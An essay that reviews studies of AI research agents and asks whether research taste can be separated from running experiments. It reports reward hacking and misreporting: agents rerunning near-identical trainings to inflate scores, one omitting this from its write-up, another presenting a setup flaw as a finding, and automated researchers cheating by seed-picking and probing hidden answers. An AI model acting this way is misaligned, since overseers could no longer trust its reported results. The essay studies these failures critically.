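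### When AI agents stop

AI systems that run research projects also have to decide whether to persist or stop, and in recent tests they have both stopped too soon and persisted too long. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. On the research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking a model whether its own draft is good enough won't reliably keep it from stopping too soon.

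An earlier round of the study, which covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), included a clear example. One task was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of those models' output so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. GPT-6 Astra mistook a flaw in its own setup for a discovery even though it had designed the experiment and seen every result, and so had all the history that an outsider would lack.

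Epoch has also tested agents on a much longer project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new way of improving a trained language model. They compared the results with SDPO, a method introduced in a paper that neither model had seen. After they adjusted for training time and excluded gains from repeated runs, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's improvement, and Fable 5 achieved none.

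After they stopped making progress, both agents kept launching nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 10 identical runs will be about 1.5 points above average even if the method does nothing. The transcripts show that both agents knew this would inflate their results. An outsider who counted the runs could have told them to stop, but Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up.

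Fable 5.1, a newer model, made the opposite mistake on the same task. It had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and began to implement the method, but gave up after several negative experiments. Usually nobody knows whether an abandoned idea would have worked, but the SDPO paper had already shown that this one did, so the fault was probably in Fable 5.1's implementation. This is the debugging problem that Sutskever described. Owen and Bye report that GPT-6 Astra, which built on a partial version of SDPO, got the highest score of the models they tested.

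Forcing an agent to continue may help one model and hurt another. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested models on reproducing 20 machine learning papers. Most of the models often stopped early, either because they judged the work complete or because they had run into a problem they judged unsolvable. In a second version, the models couldn't submit early and were told to work in small steps. The score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 13 to 24 percent, but the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21 to 16 percent. Both models are now old, and the change in instructions may explain part of the difference.

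## Giving the choice to someone who does not do the experiments

In most laboratories, the person who runs an experiment doesn't decide alone what to do next. In *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar describes a year he spent with four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He followed 19 projects, mainly by recording the weekly meetings where one member presents new results and the others question them.

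The scientists had to rethink their plans constantly. *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004) analyzed 12 meetings from three such laboratories, covering 417 results from 165 experiments. More than half of the results (223) contradicted the scientists' predictions. The scientists first blamed the method for 196 of these, looking for faults such as a wrong incubation temperature, and considered a theoretical explanation for 27. They followed up 154 of the unexpected results, and 84 happened again. They offered a theoretical explanation for 51 of those 84 and blamed the method for the other 33.

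In interviews, the scientists said they distrusted a first surprise because experimental errors are common. An outsider could easily follow that policy, but knowing which surprises to ignore is harder. The scientists didn't follow up on 69 surprises, and the counts don't show whether those were the right ones to ignore.

Colleagues who hadn't run an experiment often changed what the group made of it. At one talk, a researcher studying HIV drew 11 conclusions from five sets of findings, and the others narrowed, broadened, replaced or rejected seven of them. At another meeting, an immunologist reported that cells known for attacking the heart had also entered the joints, and that cells known for attacking the joints had also entered the heart. He couldn't explain it. The laboratory's director asked what the two kinds of cell had in common, and by the end of the meeting the group had concluded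 that entering an organ and starting the disease there were two separate mechanisms. (Dunbar changed the names of the diseases to protect the laboratory's anonymity.)

So people who don't carry out an experiment can still redirect a project. But these people were experienced experimenters in the same field, and they could question the person who had done the work.

Dunbar found that many key steps in the scientists' reasoning never reached their lab books, so a stranger who had only the books would miss them. But the scientists forgot those steps too. Dunbar asked the immunologist one week, one month, three months and nine months after the discovery how it had happened. He never recalled the analogies the group had used or that several people had worked out the answer together. Polanyi's and Collins's accounts of tacit knowledge would suggest that those steps may still have improved his later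 judgment, but his account of them would have been no more complete than his lab book.

### Taste that goes out of date

In a simple model proposed by Oliver Sourbut, who writes about AI safety, researchers develop taste by learning how experiments turn out, either by observing them directly or through textbooks and conversations with experts. Their taste loses value over time because they forget or lose touch, and because the field moves on to questions where the old lessons no longer apply.

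Suppose a researcher learns from 40 experiments a year, and a quarter of what they know goes out of date each year. Their useful experience will level off at 160 experiments' worth, because they will then lose 40 a year and gain 40. If they move into management and stop following the results, it will fall to 90 after two years.

If Sourbut is right, running experiments matters mostly because it lets you see the results. An adviser who reads every report should then choose about as well as the person writing the code, but should get steadily worse after they stop reading. A newcomer could partly catch up by reading, though Sourbut thinks this would give only a limited, one-time boost. Sourbut also expects that, without new results, thinking longer about the next experiment soon stops helping much. These are informed opinions rather than findings, but some are testable.

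### Experts and models that never touch the code

TasteVal is the most direct test of whether research taste can be separated from execution. Jaffe and Sherburn built eight AI research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training text, modeling human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. The Researcher designs the experiments and the Coder carries them out. The Coder is always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and it may not suggest experiments or interpret results in its reports. Another AI model rejects any experiment description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions to carry it out.

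Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two attempted each task, using the same Coder and the same 40 hours of processor time as the models. The best attempt on each task became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then tested 20 models, generally with six attempts per task.

They compare each attempt with the baseline by finding out how long the better of the two took to reach the other's final score. The *compute multiplier* is the expert's time divided by the model's. If the expert needed only 10 hours to reach the score that the model had after 40, the multiplier is 0.25. Averages are geometric, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1. (For models far from the experts' level, Jaffe and Sherburn compare them with another model first and then convert the result.)

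The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. On average, its final scores improved on a naive solution by only 14 percent more than the best expert's did, so its main advantage was speed. The best models' multipliers doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every three months since.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether the Researcher would have done better by running its own experiments. They had Opus 4.8 attempt all eight tasks again, this time designing the experiments, writing the code and reading its own logs.

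| Who chose and who ran the experiments | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 chose, a separate Opus 4.8 ran them | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Opus 4.8 did both | 0.80 | 0.38–1.80 |

The split version was 1.05 times as efficient as the version that did everything, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67. This is good evidence that giving up the code didn't halve the model's efficiency, but the split could still have reduced it by 30 percent or raised it by 60 percent.

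The model that did everything carried out about three times as many training runs as the other version but scored its work about half as often. It was also slightly more likely to chase chance improvements in the validation score (the practice score that Researchers can see while they work). It spent about half as much on AI models, $101 per attempt compared with $190, so a team with a fixed budget might prefer it even if both versions use processor time equally well.

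An equal result could also come from two effects that cancel out. Seeing the code might improve the choice of experiments, while having to write it might distract the model from choosing. The Coder also reran experiments when it noticed that it hadn't followed the description. A Researcher with a careless Coder would get reports on experiments that weren't run as described, much like the duplicates project's second run, and not seeing the code might hurt it more.

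Jaffe and Sherburn didn't run the same comparison on people, and the split seems to have affected people more. Researchers could ask another AI model about the Coder's progress. All 24 experts did, asking a median of 28 questions each. Models asked questions in only 69 percent of their attempts, with a median of four in those attempts. The experts also had more descriptions rejected than recent models did, mostly for being too vague, although their rejection rate fell by 69 percent between the first 10 hours of processor time and the last 10. Rejections didn't use up processor time, but if experts choose better when they write their own code, Opus 5.5's lead over them comes partly from the setup.

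### Noise, dead ends and missing scores

The experts did learn some things about execution without doing it. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts learned to distrust small gains, as the duplicates project's new engineer did, but they learned it by asking for repeat runs. They used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely asked for a repeat run, although it could have done so as easily as the experts.

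Fable 5.1 also rarely abandoned an idea. It canceled only 0.6 experiments per attempt, compared with about 5.4 for the best experts. It usually put several training runs into one experiment and canceled only when something was broken, while the experts typically changed one thing at a time. Fable 5.1's multiplier was still 1.72, though the interval runs from 0.75 to 3.70. Apparently a Researcher can do well on these tasks while being weak at judging noise and at abandoning ideas.

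More thinking between experiments seems to help. The multiplier of Anthropic's Opus 5.0 rose from 0.58 at the lowest effort setting to 1.29 at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep working during each experiment until it had produced 200,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) or the experiment had finished. It began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one and cost 53 percent more, but the interval for that ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18. Sourbut may be right that returns to thinking diminish, but thinking more than the ordinary settings allow still seems to help.

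All of these attempts had a clear validation score to aim for, which many research projects lack. In harder versions of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and the scoring method.

| Model | Multiplier with a visible score | With a hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

Both models lost at least half their efficiency, although with four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. They tried to replace the missing score by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it predicted the real test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly. Deciding what to measure is part of research taste, and the Researcher does not have to do it in the standard tasks.

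The tasks may also not require much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final solutions that AI Researchers submitted. Some tuned a known method, some combined known methods and a few modified a known method, but none contained a new component, and neither did the experts' solutions. The small difference between the two versions of Opus 4.8 therefore applies to finding good settings and combinations, and might not hold for projects that need a new idea.

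### Predicting results from someone else's record

One of TasteVal's smaller studies tests what someone who did not run the experiments can learn from a written record of them. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from 120 attempts on four tasks. For each experiment, they gave models its description, along with the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments from the same attempt, and asked them to predict its validation score.

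They measured the error relative to how much scores had typically changed between consecutive experiments in that attempt. Predicting that the next score will equal the last one gives an average error of 0.61, and predicting that it will equal the best score so far gives 0.56. No predictor could get below about 0.21, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. The best models have closed about half the gap between 0.61 and 0.21, so their typical error is around 0.41.

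A stranger can therefore get useful information from the record. But Jaffe and Sherburn left out every experiment whose description referred to an earlier one, because they wanted descriptions that made sense alone. A project's history probably matters most for those experiments. They also did not ask the Researcher who had proposed each experiment to predict its result, so we cannot tell what the stranger was missing.

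The main TasteVal results don't test separability from history either, because the same Researcher stayed with each project throughout and could keep notes. They also don't test independent scoring, because the Researcher could propose anything next and nobody scored a list of alternatives.

One detail of the setup comes closer to testing the effect of history. Some older models couldn't manage a long project, so Jaffe and Sherburn gave them a simpler arrangement in which each turn started with the task description and a record of earlier experiments and results. In preliminary tests, OpenAI's o1 and o3 did equally well with this arrangement and the standard one. Jaffe and Sherburn give no figures for this comparison, and these models probably had little insight to lose. In the main results, o1 and o3 had multipliers of only 0.07 and 0.08, and older models like o1 often just tried different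 settings for their first working solution.

### Moments when researchers took a detour

Anthropic published a test in June 2026 in which a model reads the record of someone else's project and chooses the next step. The test used sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic searched each session for a moment when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track, and found 129. Various models then read the session up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done.

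The judge preferred the proposals of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51 percent of the time. By April 2026, it preferred those of Claude Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about eight or nine points.

These percentages don't show that the models chose better than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly. Suppose a researcher and a model each find a good next step 70 percent of the time, independently. Among the cases where the researcher failed, the model will do better 70 percent of the time, even though the two are equally skilled.

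Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and there the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20 percent of the time. If every moment were one kind or the other, and a model won 64 percent of the detours and 20 percent of the rest, over two-thirds of the moments would have to be detours for it to win more than half overall. A team could still benefit from asking the model for advice at the right times, but the team would have to recognize a detour before taking it.

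The 20 percent figure also makes it less likely that the judge favored proposals because they came from other Claude models. A separate problem is that the judge knew the researcher's direction had gone badly, while nobody had tried the model's proposal, so it had no chance to fail. This hindsight probably makes the judge more accurate when a crash has one hidden cause, because the judge can tell whether a proposal would have led toward it. On an open research question, hindsight may just lead the judge to favor proposals that resemble the path the researcher eventually took.

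The test also can't isolate the effect of having taken part in a session. The researchers had taken part in the sessions while the models had only read them, but the two also differed in skill. A model might win because it is better at debugging, even without knowing everything the researcher knew. To measure the effect of taking part, Anthropic would have to compare the model with an equally capable one that had been involved from the start.

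### One difference at a time

A decisive experiment would use the same model in every role and change one thing at a time. In each round, the chooser would get a list of proposals, pick one, and see the result before the next round. There would be four versions:

| Version | Remembers earlier rounds | Sees all the proposals together | Runs the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who does everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |
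| Continuous chooser | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fresh chooser | No, but reads the full record | Yes | No |
| Fresh judge | No, but reads the full record | No, scores each one alone | No |

Each version differs from the one above it in one respect. The gap between the first two measures what is lost by not running the experiments, which is roughly what Jaffe and Sherburn measured. The gap between the continuous chooser and the fresh chooser measures what is lost when the chooser knows the project's history only from the written record. The gap between the fresh chooser and the fresh judge measures what is lost by scoring proposals independently. The judge has to read the record too, because otherwise this last gap would also include the effect of not knowing the history.

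All four versions should get the same processor time, and the same model should write their proposals from the record so far. They should also get equal thinking budgets, since Opus 5.0 did better when it thought more. The budgets can easily end up unequal. If the record is 20,000 tokens long and there are 10 proposals, a judge that scores each proposal separately reads 200,000 tokens of record per round, while a fresh chooser reads 20,000.

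If every version gets its proposals from the same source, the tests miss any better experiment that someone who remembers the project might have thought of. A second round of tests could let each chooser write its own proposals, which would measure how much knowing the project's history helps in coming up with ideas as well as in selecting them.

### Parts of the comparison that exist

Several studies of AI research agents have compared ways of giving a model its own history. *LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the fresh chooser. Its agent writes programs to solve problems in mathematics and computing, gets a score for each, and tries again. It keeps short notes, which it rewrites every round, and can look up any earlier program or result in a complete log. Yuan and colleagues removed parts of this memory and ran each version for 30 rounds on nine tasks. They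 divided each score by the best score any version reached on that task.

| What the agent had in each round | Average score |
|---|---|
| Notes and log | 0.998 |
| Log, with the notes erased every round | 0.979 |
| The whole history in view at once | 0.949 |
| Notes but no log | 0.906 |
| No memory | 0.873 |

Erasing the agent's notes did little damage as long as it could still consult the log, but losing the log did much more. This suggests that a chooser that starts fresh with a good record can do nearly as well as one that carries its own conclusions forward. Keeping the agent's whole history in view cost more than twice as much as letting it look up what it needed, and the agent did worse.

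The small average loss from erasing the notes is somewhat misleading, because more than four-fifths of the total loss came from two of the nine tasks. In one, the agent placed points to make the smallest triangle between them as large as possible, and in the other it planned delivery routes. Its scores on these tasks fell by about 6 and 8 percent. Yuan and colleagues used one inexpensive model for these comparisons and give no margins of error. Even the full version carried over only its notes and its latest attempt from one round to the next, so it wasn't a truly continuous chooser. Because the agent also wrote its own programs, the study doesn't separate choosing from execution.

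The form of the record matters. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared records on 10 machine learning competitions and 50 problems in speeding up programs on graphics processors. In the simplest version, the model saw only its most recent attempts, about six on average. Adding a single running summary of all older attempts improved results by 0.3 percent. Adding a short separate entry for every attempt, which the model could open to read in full, improved them by 8.6 percent. Both kinds of record used about the same amount of text, so the summary probably did worse because it blurred individual experiments together.

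This complicates the comparison between a continuous chooser and a fresh one. If the fresh chooser did badly with only a running summary, that would show the summary was poor, not that the history is impossible to write down. The experiment would need to try several kinds of record, and the one the fresh chooser did best with would give the fairest estimate of how much is lost by using a fresh chooser.

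A fresh chooser also has to use the record it gets. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) had to read its entire research log after every long pause or memory reset. The log eventually grew too long for it to take in properly, and the agent had to write a shorter list of general findings alongside it. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), an agent trained a model for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and failed at least six times, although its instructions said that 100 epochs didn't work and that it shouldn't try again. It reasoned that the context was different. A changed context can be a good reason to revisit a failed idea, and knowing when it is one is part of research taste, but the repeated failures suggest that this agent couldn't tell.

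Some models may not use results at all. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) found that language models choosing a series of experiments did about as well when the results of earlier experiments were shuffled. If a model ignores its results, a fresh chooser will match a continuous one, but only because neither has learned anything. Newer models seem to make better use of results. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), which had models search for genes with a particular effect, every language model tested did worse when the results of earlier rounds were hidden. The decisive experiment should include a version with shuffled results, to confirm that the continuous chooser uses them.

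Remembering earlier work can also do harm. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested five agents that carried their memory between related tasks, using nine families of tasks. On average, the agents found good solutions sooner, but some stuck to ideas from earlier tasks or chose badly among their final candidates, which could cancel the benefit. Only one agent, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, kept a substantial advantage after stricter checks. On some projects, then, a chooser who is new to the work might do better than one who has followed it throughout.

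None of these studies had a judge score each proposal alone while a matched chooser saw the whole list.

### How large the experiment would have to be

TasteVal gives an idea of how much work a precise answer would take. Its interval for the effect of splitting the roles, 0.69 to 1.67, is a factor of about 1.56 either way. Suppose the goal is to narrow this to about 10 percent either way. Ratios are easiest to handle as logarithms:

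- The current interval is ln(1.67/0.69)/2 = 0.44 either way.
- The target is ln(1.1) = 0.095 either way.
- The interval therefore has to shrink by a factor of 0.44/0.095, or about 4.6.

Errors of this kind shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, so the experiment needs about 4.6² = 21 times as many tasks, or roughly 170 instead of eight. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each task took 30 hours to design and build, so the new ones would take nearly 5,000 hours. Six attempts per task in each of the two versions would use about 82,000 hours of processor time. At the prices Jaffe and Sherburn report, the processor time would cost around $200,000 and the AI models another $300,000. Testing all four versions would cost roughly twice as much.

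More attempts at the same eight tasks would help less, because they would reduce only the effect of luck in individual attempts and wouldn't show whether the results hold for other tasks. A smaller experiment would be enough to find a large effect. For example, eight tasks would probably be enough if reading the record instead of doing the experiments cut a chooser's efficiency to a third.

Copying half-finished projects could reduce the work the comparison takes. A team could stop a project after 20 hours, give the same record and list of proposals to a fresh chooser and a fresh judge, and carry out whatever each one picked. The Researcher who had worked on the project so far could serve as the continuous chooser. Whenever two of them picked the same proposal, the team would have to run it only once. Because all the copies would share the same history, differences in how the project had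 gone up to that point couldn't affect the comparison. Each copy would have to continue beyond the next experiment, for long enough to show what the choice had made possible, because a probe that settles which of two projects will work seems useless until somebody uses its result.

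## Running the whole loop of proposing, ranking and testing

Several AI systems already write proposals, rank them, and use what they learn to write the next batch. These systems differ a lot in what they learn from and in how far they get before anyone runs an experiment.

### A cycle of Google's AI co-scientist

Google announced its AI co-scientist in 2025. A scientist gives it a goal in ordinary language, such as finding existing drugs that might treat a type of leukemia. Copies of a language model with different instructions then go through a cycle:

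1. A generator reads papers and writes hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists.
2. A critic reviews each hypothesis for correctness, novelty and whether anyone could test it.
3. The hypotheses enter an Elo tournament. The leading ones face each other in simulated debates of several turns, and the rest get quicker comparisons.
4. Another copy combines, simplifies or extends the leaders. Its versions enter the tournament as new competitors, so a bad revision can't displace a good original.
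5. A last copy reads the reviews and debates and notes the faults that keep coming up. The system adds these notes to the other copies' instructions for the next cycle.

The critic scores hypotheses almost independently, because it reviews them one at a time. The tournament ratings and the notes record the history. The language model never changes, so a fresh copy with the same files is equivalent to the copy it replaces.

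But this history consists mainly of opinions, because the cycle includes no experiments and results enter only if a scientist adds them. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 survey, warns that tournaments and debates of this kind all amount to one model grading another. If the generator, critic and tournament judge all overrate the same fashionable type of idea, an idea of that type can pass every step and then influence the notes for the next cycle.

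Laboratory tests have supported some of the co-scientist's hypotheses. Drugs it proposed inhibited leukemia cells at doses doctors could use, and tests in lab-grown liver tissue supported its proposed targets for liver fibrosis. Its explanation of how certain bacteria exchange genes also matched a laboratory's unpublished findings. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) calls laboratory support rare for systems that generate ideas. However, scientists tested only a handful of hypotheses, so there is no success rate to compare with other systems, and no way to tell whether the hypotheses that lost the tournament would have done worse.

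### A cycle of DeepScientist

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScientist*, put the experiments inside the loop. Their system starts from a published AI method, such as one for detecting machine-written text, and tries to beat it. It keeps a database called the Findings Memory, with a record of every idea and the results of those it has tested. Each cycle has four steps:

1. A model reads the memory, or the most relevant records if there are too many, and writes a batch of ideas for overcoming some limitation of the current method.
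2. A reviewer model, which also gets the memory, gives each idea three scores from 0 to 100, for utility (*u*), quality (*q*) and exploration value (*e*).
3. The system picks the idea with the highest value of *w*₁*u* + *w*₂*q* + κ*e*, where the weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and κ are fixed in advance.
4. A coding agent tries the idea out, and the result goes into the memory. If the idea beats the existing method, other agents run further experiments and write a paper.

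The number κ sets how much weight the system gives exploration. Suppose *w*₁ and *w*₂ are both 1, a safe idea scores 80, 70 and 20, and a strange one scores 60, 60 and 90. The safe idea wins by 154 to 138 when κ is 0.2, but the strange one wins by 165 to 160 when κ is 0.5.

Weng and colleagues call this an upper confidence bound, after a family of bandit rules that add a bonus to options the decision-maker has rarely tried. Those rules usually calculate the bonus from the number of trials. Here the reviewer model generates it, so the bonus is only as good as the model's estimate of its own uncertainty.

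The reviewer scores each idea separately, but the scores aren't quite independent because it can see the records of other ideas. This is probably an advantage, since when one idea fails, the reviewer can mark down a related idea that nobody has tried, which a Gittins index can't do. But the published formula compares only the newest batch, so an idea that narrowly loses seems to get another chance only if the generator returns to it.

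### Five thousand ideas and 21 successes

DeepScientist worked on three tasks for about a month, using 16 GPUs, and three human experts checked its output. It produced over 5,000 ideas, tested about 1,100 and had 21 successes. This took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 950 per success. On the task of identifying which AI agent had caused a team's failure, one new method raised accuracy from 16.7 to 47.5 percent. The best method for speeding up text generation gained only 1.9 percent.

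The success rate depends heavily on the aim. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that needed only about ten ideas per starting paper, but it aimed for a single improvement on each, and people filtered out some of the ideas.

Weng and colleagues also tested the ranking by having the system try 100 randomly chosen ideas for each of three tasks. The success rate was effectively zero, compared with 1 to 3 percent for the ideas the system had selected. Suppose none of the 300 random ideas worked. If selection made no difference, five or six should have succeeded, and the chance of none succeeding would have been about 0.3 percent, so the ranking almost certainly helped. But if the system had selected every good idea in the pool, the random sample would have contained only about one success on average, and none 28 percent of the time. The test therefore can't show how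 many good ideas the system passed over.

Experts examined 300 failed tests and found that about 60 percent had ended early because of implementation errors, so they provided little evidence about the ideas. If that rate holds for all the failures, only about 450 of the 1,100 ideas were properly tested, and nearly 5 percent of those succeeded. The memory would also have contained hundreds of records like the duplicates project's second run. If the reviewer treats those records as evidence against the ideas, the loop will steer away from directions it never properly tested.

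The memory also did some good. On text detection, the system produced three methods in two weeks, each better than the last, by looking for weaknesses in its previous success. In a separate one-week trial, 4 processors that shared their findings produced 1 success, and 16 that did so produced 11. Weng and colleagues suspect that sharing failures made the larger group more efficient, but confirming that would take a few runs without a shared memory.

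### Changing the search rule

A loop can do badly because its ideas are poor or because its rule for choosing among them is poor. One way to find the cause is to keep the idea generator fixed and change the rule.

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) split an agent into operators, which write or revise a program, and a search policy, which picks the program to work on next. They tested agents on 22 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to solve machine learning problems. An existing agent, AIDE, has operators for drafting, debugging and improving programs, and its policy is greedy, meaning it normally works on the best program so far. Toledo and colleagues kept AIDE's operators but replaced its policy with each of two more elaborate ones, Monte Carlo tree search and evolutionary search. Monte Carlo tree search favors lines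 of attempts that have done well or that the agent has explored little. Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs and makes new ones from them.

Toledo and colleagues concluded that AIDE's operators, not its search policy, were holding it back. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes the gains from the more advanced policies as marginal. Toledo and colleagues then rewrote the operators. The new ones had the model write simple programs first. When drafting or improving a program, the model saw only the other attempts that started from the same point, which made it less likely to repeat itself. The best combination of new operators and policy won a medal in 47.7 percent of attempts, up from 39.6 percent for the previous best.

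A better final choice of which program to submit would have brought an even larger gain. Agents make this choice by validation score. If they had used the hidden test score instead, they would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often. Real agents can't see that score, but the difference shows how much a search can lose by selecting on a slightly wrong measure.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six complete agents on 18 research tasks. All six used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the same code editor and the same budget of 100 experiments. An elaborate tree search came first, improving on the starting method by an average of 0.193 on a scale where 1 is the full range of the measure. The simplest agent, which keeps a change only if it raises the validation score, averaged 0.192. The agent that used Monte Carlo tree search came last.

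The simple agent did best on tasks where small changes often helped, and it got stuck where most changes failed. Zou and colleagues therefore built a seventh agent that starts out greedy and tries several branches once it stops improving. It beat the other six, but they designed it after seeing how those six behaved. *FML-bench* (2025), an earlier version of the benchmark, had found that agents with more varied attempts did better. In the 2026 study, which controlled for differences in code editing, the variety of solutions had no significant association with results. The 2026 study still didn't isolate the effect of the search rule, because each agent kept its own prompts and form of memory.

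These results seem to conflict with DeepScientist's, where removing the ranking removed nearly all the successes, but the experiments made different comparisons. Toledo and Zou compared one sensible rule with another, while Weng and colleagues compared a rule with random choice. The rules also ranked different things. A search policy mostly chooses among programs that have already been run and scored, whereas DeepScientist's reviewer ranks untried ideas, which is much closer to research taste.

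### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a loop with no central ranking. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Each copy chose its own experiments and posted its findings to a shared forum.

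The score was the share of the performance gap recovered. If the weak teacher gets 60 percent of answers right and the strong model would get 80 percent after training on the correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 75 percent recovers 15 of the 20 points and scores 0.75. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. After five more days, the nine copies had reached 0.97, having worked a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

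People had already made many of the choices that call for taste. They picked the measure, the data, the two models and the problem itself, which they chose partly because it has a single measure of success. They also gave each copy a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the two researchers.

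The comparison with people is also a little uneven, because the researchers were tuning published methods, while the copies could invent new ones and submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the study, acknowledges that this unlimited scoring essentially turned the test data into validation data. On new subjects, the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which could have been noise. A better attempt might work, since they tried only one method, with a simple way of reading the model's preferences.

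Some smaller trials during development bear on whether a list of proposals can replace a researcher's judgment during the work. In one, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, which did much worse than giving the copies vague directions and letting them work out the ideas as they went. The pool was full of near-repeats. Many of its ideas sounded good but failed in practice, and by then the copies had committed computing time that they would otherwise have redirected at the first bad sign.

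Wen, Qiu and colleagues also criticize evolutionary search for judging an idea only by its final score. If an idea scores badly because training became numerically unstable, a rule based only on the score may drop the whole direction, while an agent that reads the training logs can find the fault, change a setting and run it again. This is a good argument against recording little more than the score, but a weaker one against ranking, because a judge could also read the logs before giving the project a new score. The team did not validate these development findings at full scale.

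### When volume can replace taste

Anthropic suggests that volume might make up for a lack of taste, since agents that can run many inexpensive experiments may happen to find what a researcher with good taste would have chosen. Wen, Qiu and colleagues go further and say it is debatable whether taste is needed at all, or just diversity, if only the results count. Several directions they had expected to fail succeeded.

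How much good taste saves depends on how much compute each test takes. Suppose one idea in 250 works, and good taste raises that to one in 50. If each test takes 2 GPU-hours, taste saves an average of 400 GPU-hours per success, which a laboratory might not notice. If each test takes 1,000 GPU-hours, it saves 200,000. Training runs in Anthropic's study took less than two hours each. Weng and colleagues think that DeepScientist's approach suits fields with quick feedback and is impractical for now in drug synthesis or in training large models from scratch.

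Testing at high volume also creates more chances to game the measure of success. Some of the automated researchers tried many random seeds and kept whichever happened to score best. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks. Anthropic caught and disqualified the cheating entries, but such cases would be much harder to spot in a field without a clear score.

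### The proposals a ranker never gets

Even a perfect ranker will miss the best idea if that idea isn't among the proposals it receives. The team could follow the search index and look for more proposals when the existing ones score badly, but that works only if the search can find better ones.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six language models access to the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, and collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them. They then compared the proposals with the papers that researchers in the same areas published between January and August 2026. Another model summarized each document under headings such as its problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and a judge model decided which parts of each human paper had a counterpart among the proposals. Rare matches, such as a shared research plan, counted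 for more than common ones.

Zhong and colleagues matched the 2026 papers with one another to get a human baseline. The AI proposals reached 18 percent of that baseline on average, and 26 percent on the literature they cited. Matching rose slowly as the number of proposals grew from 300 to the number of human papers, and it leveled off far below the baseline.

The breakdown by part shows where the ideas diverge. These figures are averages over the four areas, for models that had been given a topic:

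| Share of human papers with a match | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other human papers | 24.3% | 35.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout's proposals | 7.1% | 13.7% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals | 2.4% | 3.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Both models matched human papers much more often on what to study than on how to study it, partly because approaches are more specific and even human papers rarely share them. Compared with the rate at which human papers match each other, DeepSeek's shortfall is clearly largest for approaches and plans, while Llama's is about the same in every category.

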